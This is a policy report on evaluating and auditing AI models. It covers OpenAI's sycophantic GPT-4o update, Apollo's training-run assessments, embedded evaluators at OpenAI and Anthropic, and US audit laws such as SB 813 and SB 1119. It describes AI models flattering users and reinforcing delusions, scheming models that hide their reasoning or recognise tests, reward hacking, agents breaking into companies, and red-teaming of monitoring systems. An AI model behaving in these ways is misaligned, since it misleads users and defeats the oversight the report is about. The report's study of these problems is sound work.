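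Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also uses thresholds. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's review of the system card (the report a developer publishes on a model's testing) for Claude Mythos 5.2, discusses decisions under the policy about biological threats, misalignment and autonomy. He disputed the decision on autonomy, and he had an outside figure to compare with the company's judgement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had tested an early version of the underlying model and estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Critics have no such figure for Anthropic's two studies of personal advice and delegated judgement, because only Anthropic holds the conversations the studies are based on.

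### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

Nine days after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI was unusually frank about how its own testing failed in a later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

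OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers against several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 6 on the main signal and 5 on the user signal, while a flattering answer scores 4 and 9. If the user signal has weight *w* and the main signal 1 − *w*, the honest answer's combined score is 6 − *w* and the flattering answer's is 4 + 5*w*. The flattering answer scores higher overall once *w* exceeds one third, even though the honest answer scores higher on the main signal.

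OpenAI then put the update through its usual checks. Automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. The company's expert testers also talked to the model in sessions known internally as "vibe checks". Some said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.

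No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. The company had researchers working on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but had not made their work part of that process. Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, and it used its deception evaluations more to track general progress than to block releases. It therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and its testers' unease, and it released the update because users in the trial had liked it. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

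OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of ChatGPT praising almost any idea and supporting delusions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. This supports the developers' claim that they can fix the problems they find, although the public helped find this one.

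OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when they are hard to quantify, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. It did not promise any outside evaluator a role in release decisions.

OpenAI's framework would not have brought in an outside tester either, because GPT-4o had become worse for its users without becoming more capable. OpenAI commits to working with third parties when it decides that a release needs deeper testing of a tracked capability, and the framework covers minor updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Google likewise repeats its full assessment only when a new version has meaningful new capabilities.

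Restoring the old version did not end the problem either, at least in one case. In May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the faulty update, a Canadian recruiter named Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT about the number pi, which his eight-year-old son was studying. He then spent three weeks convinced that he and the chatbot had made a discovery that endangered the world, and contacted security agencies to warn them. Whenever he doubted the discovery, ChatGPT gave him new arguments for it, according to *Cuando la IA te da siempre la razón* in the Uruguayan newspaper El País.

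### Engagement and the later improvements

Critics of self-assessment argue that a company will not readily measure a harm that makes its product more popular. The GPT-4o episode gives them some support, since users' approval helped cause the sycophancy and persuaded OpenAI to release the update. Research that Anthropic published in 2023 had already found, according to El País, that people tended to give better ratings to answers that matched their own views, and sometimes preferred a convincing, agreeable answer to a correct one. Still, judging by OpenAI's account, the company seems to have trusted the wrong measure rather than hidden a bad result.

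OpenAI has since measured these harms repeatedly. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes tests of emotional reliance, published after the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts. Digital Trends, summarising a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, gives later figures from OpenAI along with two outside studies. Stanford researchers got a less encouraging result when they examined how the known weaknesses of language models had changed over the years. Gubailovsky, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports that the newest models hardly ever invent references, but that three weaknesses have grown, including the tendency to agree with the user.

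| Reported result | Who measured it |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor | OpenAI |
| An October 2025 update cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent | OpenAI |
| Newer models followed safety policy in about 99 per cent of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, against 86 per cent for an earlier model | OpenAI |
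| GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o | City University of New York and King's College London |
| GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence | Transluce |
| Sycophancy has increased in newer language models | Stanford |

The two outside studies of OpenAI's models also found improvement, though they do not confirm the company's percentages. Their findings make it hard to dismiss the improvement as public relations. The Stanford result need not contradict them, because a model can handle a crisis better than its predecessor and still agree too readily that a user's sister was in the wrong.

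OpenAI's 99 per cent figure applies to single responses, and a long conversation contains many. If failures were independent, a conversation with 50 responses would have about a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one. In practice failures probably cluster, so fewer conversations would contain any, but some would contain several. OpenAI was also checking responses against its own policy. Common Sense Media, which set its own standard, judged ChatGPT much more harshly the same month.

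All three of OpenAI's figures concern what its models write. The company is also in the best position to find out whether people who used to talk to ChatGPT for hours every night now do so less, and whether the change in the model contributed. That comparison would address the critics' argument more directly, because a good result for users might show up as a fall in usage.

OpenAI can also measure a problem without telling the public. In November 2026 the New York Times reported on an internal document that an OpenAI employee had leaked to one of its journalists. According to Clubic's summary of the article, about 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations were requests for life advice, nearly half of them about difficulties with other people. The leak revealed that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had found that ChatGPT could amplify a user's emotions and speak confidently about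 things it could not know, such as whether a former partner's feelings would return. A spokeswoman replied that OpenAI had worked with mental health experts to design a test of how new versions answer difficult relationship questions.

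## The case for evaluators working inside AI companies

The public learned only through a leak that OpenAI's staff had found ChatGPT amplifying its users' emotions. An evaluator working inside OpenAI might have come across the same document and could have asked the staff who wrote it what they had done about the problem. Supporters of embedding think outsiders need this kind of access because tests of a finished model come too late, when the developer is already keen to release it, and because the model's answers don't reveal which part of its training produced them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, on how hard it is to make test results informative beyond the settings of the test.

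### Apollo's training-run assessments

The fullest version of the argument is Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), which concerns scheming. A scheming model pursues goals its developer did not intend while hiding its intentions or abilities. Testers can catch it if they see it misbehave or if its written reasoning reveals the scheming. A model that avoids both mistakes would pass every test of the finished product.

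Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An early checkpoint might reason openly about how to game its tests before further training hides this behavior. Apollo considers this likely but is very uncertain. It also worries that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, could hide the problem in tests of the finished model.

Apollo proposes three levels of access:

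- **Checkpoint evaluations.** The evaluator tests intermediate versions of the model without seeing the training data.
- **Data inspections.** The evaluator examines the training examples, the tasks the developer set, the rewards it gave and the model's recorded attempts.
- **Process reviews.** The developer documents what went wrong during training and how it responded. If it repeatedly trained away suspicious reasoning, it may have taught the model to hide the reasoning.

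Apollo discusses the method only in relation to scheming, but the GPT-4o episode suggests that the method could also help users. An outsider inspecting the training would have seen that OpenAI had added a reward for thumbs-up ratings, and could have asked whether that reward favoured flattery.

Developers already monitor their own training runs, but Apollo expects them to look mainly for faults that hurt the product, and thinks the teams responsible are too rushed to do much more. A developer that did look for scheming and found none would also struggle to convince anyone, because the evidence is in secret data. An outsider could read the data and publish only the conclusion. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it would gain if they became standard. It admits that nobody has a proven method yet, and that outsiders can't develop one without access that developers hesitate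 to give. It suggests starting with a small slice of training data, or with an old run whose secrets are now much less valuable.

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, agreed in November 2026, puts part of this into practice by looking for evidence that would confirm or refute stated safety claims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four: that training did not reward subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions; that strong tests do not provoke it; that models have not attempted it when used inside the company; and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo could refute the third claim by finding one recorded attempt, but it could never fully prove the claim from clean records. If it found no attempts, the most it could report is that result, which records it searched, and how.

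None of the four claims concerns the public. But a company could claim, for example, that it never rewarded a model for keeping users talking, and an embedded evaluator could check that claim against the training rewards.

### The September pledges

Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face and other companies. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised "employee level" access.

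The two companies also made promises about publication. Reuters reported that Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" some days later. On 22 September OpenAI listed four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles include time to fix problems before findings are published.

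Late that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. In the voluntary, one-page accord, the companies promise, among other things, to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices, but it does not specify how. Either a short contract with a consultancy or a permanent team with access to internal records might satisfy it.

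Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in September, in a letter that more than 200 researchers signed. They asked for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### The dispute over publication

The companies and the evaluators then had to turn the promises into contracts. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. One of the sources said the measures under discussion included company staff watching the evaluators at work.

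Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports. It said that it redacted confidential information and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that could prevent an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

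The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a company that never changes an evaluator's conclusion can still remove the evidence for it, and the facts it most wants to keep secret may be the ones that show how risky its model is.

### Anthropic's arrangements

On 15 October Anthropic announced three tiers of access for evaluators, described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge publicly. The third adds employee-level access. The first tier partly confirms what Reuters had reported earlier that week, since new evaluators do need Anthropic's permission to publish.

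Six employees of METR, the non-profit that evaluates frontier models, are in the third tier. They have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is to work on model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended, but the arrangement is at an early stage.

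SecureBio works on misuse. METR examines the level of risk, incidents and the company's practices, which could in principle include manipulation, but it specialises in loss of control. Anthropic has also put customer data off limits, so METR could not repeat Anthropic's studies of how people use Claude for personal advice. Even the most generous access arrangement of 2026 does not give outsiders the records that would reveal most about emotional dependence.

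### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The first assessments focus on alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and safeguards. They cover models in training or in use inside the company, so they mostly do not cover ChatGPT's users.

METR intends to test the systems that monitor models and to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, although ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says it will also publish what it discovers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work. Goodfire's findings may well make models safer but will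 do less to inform outsiders.

OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that the programme does not meet Altman's stronger promise of 12 September, and that OpenAI had not mentioned that promise. Transluce agrees that its own access will fall short, describing it as not comparable to an employee's.

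### Transluce's six-week pilot

Transluce's assessment is the only one of the four whose stated subject includes manipulation. It also comes closest to the independent evaluation that Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, called for in May. Transluce published the terms on 13 November in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, reviewing the tests OpenAI runs on models after post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes a model's behaviour. They will assess how well those tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

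The main task, then, is to evaluate OpenAI's evaluations. In an invented example, an automated judge reads 1,000 test conversations and flags 10 as manipulative, all correctly. Transluce reads 200 of the other 990 and finds manipulation in 4. That suggests the judge missed about 20 cases, so it catches roughly one in three and the true rate is about 3 per cent instead of 1, though an estimate from 4 cases would be rough. A weakness in the test conversations themselves would be harder to quantify. If they are all short, the evaluation could miss manipulation that appears only after weeks of use, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

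Transluce will have access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. It will see their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. This is especially useful for detecting deception. If a shopping assistant says that only two pairs of shoes are left, the customer can't tell a lie from a stock error, but the assistant may have written in its reasoning that a false shortage would close the sale. Transluce can also read safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and can run some of its own tests.

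OpenAI decides how much access Transluce gets. Transluce will review "select" evaluations and can ask for more, but OpenAI may refuse. If OpenAI showed only its better tests, Transluce could form too favourable a view of the rest. As a partial safeguard, Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined to share and how this affected its conclusions, though this covers only material Transluce knows to ask for.

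OpenAI must also approve each team member, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Nearly everything Transluce will see at OpenAI is non-public, so how much this restricts the report depends on how much OpenAI asks to redact. Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

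The other restriction bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed manipulation in an unreleased model, it could report this to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete findings, but it could not warn the people who would later use the model.

The pilot has produced no results yet. Even if it succeeds, it would mostly address propensity and whether OpenAI's tests detect it. Transluce does not mention any work on emotional dependence, and its plan does not include measuring what happens to users.

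### How the terms compare

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes the limits on what the team may see, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* gives more detail on METR's position.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors, without customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents |
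| **Redaction** | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| **Staff interviews** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Only staff whom OpenAI has authorised | None announced |
| **Disputes** | METR may criticise redactions publicly | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and the board committee, which Transluce can also approach directly |

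The companies also want to stop evaluators from carrying secrets to a rival. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which typically make someone wait before taking a post that conflicts with their last one. Anthropic instead hides the embedded team's work even from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects, and it withholds model architecture from the evaluators because they may also work for other companies. Waiting periods and secrecy make it harder for evaluators to apply what they learn at one developer to the next, which is one of Apollo's reasons for using outsiders.

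The terms differ most on conversations with staff. Apollo cannot publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that her team dropped an awkward test, Apollo can investigate, but it must find the records or get OpenAI to confirm the claim before publishing it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal.

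Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* adds that assessors approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore could not discuss a complaint about her managers with the assessors without the company knowing they were talking. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also objected that assessors could not read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

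### The October dismissals

Employees had a recent reason to be careful, because OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The three researchers gave their side on 8 October, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had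 leaked intellectual property. He denied leaking any. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three warned that the dismissals were frightening their former colleagues and urged the company to keep working with outside researchers.

OpenAI responded the next day in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what their letter described. OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

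OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Korbak also feared that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR five weeks later, which counts against that prediction but does not show why he lost his job. Even if all three dismissals were justified, they may discourage other employees from speaking openly, because someone unsure what they are allowed to tell an evaluator has good reason to say little.

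### Access and independence

Rumman Chowdhury, the evaluation specialist quoted at the start of this report, told Reuters that evaluators with privileged access know "it comes at a cost". A company that controls access can therefore influence a report without editing it.

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack provided some evidence for this. The investigators had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and said OpenAI's redactions and feedback had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and edited the report.

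Apollo answers the general charge by pointing to other fields that manage the same tension. Financial auditors see secret company information, and chip factories handle designs from competing customers. Without confidentiality, evaluators would see much less. Anthropic similarly compares evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners answer to a public authority, and banks cannot choose or refuse them.

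METR can also cite results that were unwelcome to the companies. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In November, when Amodei was calling for a slowdown and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The November assessment was separate from the embedded programme, but it relied on internal data and staff interviews.

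Redactions limited how precisely METR could present its estimates of the acceleration, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as necessary to protect commercial secrets and avoid showing others how to go faster, but he accepts in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that they made METR's work harder to check.

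The METR cases suggest that evaluators with confidential access can still criticize a company, but readers must take more of the criticism on trust. Transluce's answer is to disclose its working conditions under a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum and to continue its public research, since it does not think embedded assessments can replace other forms of oversight. Readers can learn from the disclosure where evidence is missing, but not what that evidence would have shown or which questions an evaluator avoided to protect its relationship with the company. Transluce hopes to begin a broader assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, though the two have not yet agreed on terms. OpenAI will have the right to read the first report before the public does.

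## The case for licensed auditors under law

Embedded evaluators can work inside a company only as long as the company allows it. Supporters of licensing want the state to decide who is fit to audit AI systems, and some also want to require companies to be audited. The state could revoke a licence, so an auditor that was too lenient with one client would risk losing the right to work for all of them.

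### How an independent verification organization works

To become an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body applies to a public authority, which judges its expertise, methods and independence. In Connecticut the authority is the Department of Consumer Protection, in an Ohio bill the attorney general, and in a federal draft the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that tests AI models.

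The IVO then examines a system against stated requirements and reports whether it meets them. Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to a particular version of a product, its intended users and the conditions of its use. If an IVO cleared a companion app for adults who chat in English, the finding would not cover 14-year-olds who chat in Spanish, and the IVO would have to reassess the app when it moved to a new model. Before testing begins, the IVO would list the evidence it needs, and an arbitrator with binding powers would settle disputes over access. Transluce has no such arbitrator at OpenAI. Kalkar and colleagues would also let an IVO report that it had too little evidence to judge, so that a company could not pass by withholding its records.

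A favourable finding might reassure customers or insurers, but the most contested reward is protection in court. California's SB 813 initially offered broad protection. Under the March 2025 draft, a developer facing a personal injury claim could defend itself by showing that a designated private body had certified its product, unless the claim alleged intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the draft, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), objects that the threat of liability makes companies careful, and that immunity leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause.

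The legislature weakened this protection in stages. The defence became a presumption, which the injured person could try to rebut, that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

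Suppose parents sue over a chatbot that encouraged their son to harm himself. Under the March 2025 draft of SB 813, a certificate could have defeated their claim even if the company had been careless. The final law lets the court weigh the audit against the chat logs. This is fairer to the parents, but it gives the company less reason to hire an auditor, which the law does not require.

Supporters prefer private specialists to a government agency mainly because they expect specialists to move faster. SB 813's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, wanted standards from independent experts "who can nimbly adapt to evolving technology", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Brundage and colleagues also do not want to rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and agility. A specialist firm could rewrite its test of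 manipulation within weeks of a new model's release, while an agency might need a public consultation to change a rule. Brundage and colleagues would still have the government approve the standards of a non-profit "auditor of auditors", which could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

Private auditors also have their own interests. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, estimated in 2025 that only a handful of bodies, including itself, were likely to qualify for designation. The draft it supported at the time let applicants audit their own independence from the industry and barred the attorney general from changing their plans. The final law instead requires a state agency to set criteria for independence. Kalkar and colleagues cite Fathom's polling, in which 67 per cent of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs, as part of their evidence of public support.

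### The four AI Assurance Levels

A licence shows that an auditor is competent, but not how closely it examined a particular company. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how close an audit was. The higher the level, the less the auditor takes on trust. Their examples concern matters such as hacking and undisclosed training runs. The table applies the levels to a company's claim that its model does not manipulate users, and the conclusions in it are invented.

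| Level | Time and access | What the auditor might conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1**, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model and a little internal information | Three weeks of testing found no pattern of manipulation in this product | The company may have described its practices inaccurately, or the tests may have been too simple |
| **AAL-2**, moderate | Months; test logs, samples of training data and staff interviews | The company's own manipulation tests gave similar results when rerun, and its customers receive the model tested | Problems may lie in products or records the auditor did not sample |
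| **AAL-3**, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any system or decision | No model released this year exceeded the agreed rate of manipulation, and monitoring should reveal any change | The company may have corrupted the monitoring itself |
| **AAL-4**, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | The same holds even if the company has tried hard to cheat | The company may have found a method of evasion that nobody anticipated |

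An AAL-2 audit might have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025, because an auditor interviewing staff could have heard the testers' doubts and learned that OpenAI had no release test for it. An AAL-1 auditor might have noticed the flattery by talking to the model, but would have been less likely to discover why OpenAI had missed it.

Either audit would have had to cover that update, because a finding about the previous version was already out of date. Brundage and colleagues therefore want certificates to lapse or drop to a lower level when something material changes. They stress that a company can alter a product's behaviour without replacing the model, for example by rewriting its standing instructions, giving it a memory or sending some users to a different model. Any of these changes could make a companion product more clingy.

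Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January, they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, with AAL-3 and AAL-4 possible during 2027 if large investments began soon. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI fit AAL-1 in length, but checking a company's own evaluations is closer to AAL-2 work. Small companion-app companies may struggle to afford even an AAL-1 audit, which might cost $300,000 to $600,000 by the paper's very uncertain estimate.

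Greater access does not correct the flaws in a poor test. An AAL-4 auditor could be sure she had every transcript and still undercount the manipulative ones if her automated judge missed the subtler cases.

### American audit laws and bills

Kalkar and colleagues list eight American measures on IVOs or AI auditors as they stood in October 2026. The table adds a ninth, California's law on companion chatbots.

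| Measure | Status | Must companies undergo audits? | Risks covered | Manipulation or dependence included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 813** | Signed September 2026 | No | Risks from AI systems and models, with no list | Neither named nor excluded |
| **California AB 1405** | Signed September 2026 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Not specified | Not specified |
| **California SB 1119** | Signed September 2026 | Yes, if their companion chatbots admit children | Harm to children | Yes, several forms of both |
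| **Connecticut HB 5222** | Passed May 2026 | No; a pilot with up to five IVOs | Risks and harms set by the state | Depends on the state's standards |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Catastrophic risks | Not unless catastrophic |
| **Virginia HB 797** | Enacted April 2026 | No; it orders a study | Personal injury and property damage | Not named |
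| **Ohio HB 628** | Introduced December 2025 | No | Whatever each IVO chooses to assess | Only if an IVO chooses them |
| **Great American AI Act** | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Proposes audits of frontier models twice a year | Catastrophic risks | Not unless catastrophic |
| **FRONTIER AI Act** | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Yes, very large frontier developers, twice a year | Catastrophic risks | Not unless catastrophic |

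The schemes broad enough to include manipulation are mostly voluntary, and those that would compel audits mostly concern catastrophe. SB 1119 is the exception.

When Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that California could not expect industry "to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither law stops a company from assessing itself, and Senator McNerney's office calls SB 813 a voluntary framework. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to decide what an IVO must show to be designated, so the state may have none for some time.

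Earlier versions of SB 813 would have done more about manipulation. The 2025 version would have required applicants to explain how they would address "malign persuasion", along with hacking, weapons and models that act autonomously or leak out of the developer's control. The legislature later removed that list. By June 2026, the bill instead called for a state commission to write safety standards, some stricter than existing law. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and its standards, according to a letter from BSA, a software trade association. BSA welcomed the changes but still considered a separate California scheme for IVOs premature.

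AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of auditors by January 2029, and anyone can use it to report an auditor's misconduct. From then on, auditors must register before they sell or carry out an audit covered by the law. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version forbids them to seek or accept one during the audit, which seems to let an auditor join the client soon afterwards.

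Illinois took nearly the opposite approach from SB 813. It requires large frontier developers to undergo audits by competent auditors who are financially independent of them, but names no authority to license those auditors. In Virginia, the bill as introduced, published by the Virginia General Assembly, defined an IVO as a body licensed by the state's information technology agency. According to PolicyRisk, the version that became law only directs a legislative commission to study whether such a scheme would be feasible.

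Connecticut's pilot gives companies some legal benefit for taking part, because those that pass can obtain "evidentiary support" for use in civil cases. The draft Great American AI Act would instead protect the IVOs, which could be sued only for wilful misconduct. A family harmed by a product that an IVO had carelessly passed would have no claim against the IVO. The draft would also override some state laws on AI.

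Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". She sees California's laws as groundwork for later requirements. A legislature that wanted to require audits for manipulation could build on the register and the designation criteria.

### Audits of companion chatbots

California's legislature first tried to ban companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexually explicit conversation. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (California Legislature, 2025). Common Sense Media, which had sponsored it, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they halted the measure after child-safety and civil society groups objected to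 it and to bypassing the legislature.

Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, and Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes it as the first American law to require independent child safety audits. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, which publicly supported the bill on the day of the signing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

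The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, as National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains, but not customer service bots. From 1 July 2027, a company that admits children must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from doing any of a long list of things. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives the text, which includes:

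- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support;
- praising or flattering her out of proportion to the context;
- discouraging her from taking breaks, or suggesting that she needs to return often;
- claiming to be conscious or to have emotions;
- claiming to understand her because of a special relationship;
- asking her to spend money to keep the relationship going.

These describe conduct, so a tester can look for most of them in a transcript without first defining manipulation. Flattery is harder to identify because the tester must judge how much praise something deserves, such as a child's poem.

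The company must also assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. It must summarise its tests and, if it used only public benchmarks, explain why. An update is substantial if it materially changes how the chatbot functions or performs. The GPT-4o update would arguably have qualified, whereas the criterion in OpenAI's own framework is a gain in capability.

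The independent audit mainly covers internal controls. The auditor checks whether the company has set up and followed policies that comply with the law, and the lead auditor must certify the result under penalty of perjury. The law sets no acceptable failure rate. If a chatbot still pleaded with a child not to leave in 1 out of 200 conversations, the auditor would have to decide whether the company's precautions had been reasonable.

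Under SB 1119, California's attorney general can obtain an audit report for cause but must keep it confidential. The company publishes only its own description of its safety policy, so parents may never read the audit's findings. This falls short of the free publication that 42 attorneys general requested in December 2025. The bill does let outsiders report incidents directly to the company, and a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue.

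Its definition of an audit closely resembles the one in SB 813, so its auditors will probably have to join California's register. But the duties they check begin up to 18 months before the register must open, and until it opens, companies could use unregistered auditors.

### Catastrophic risk and everyday harm

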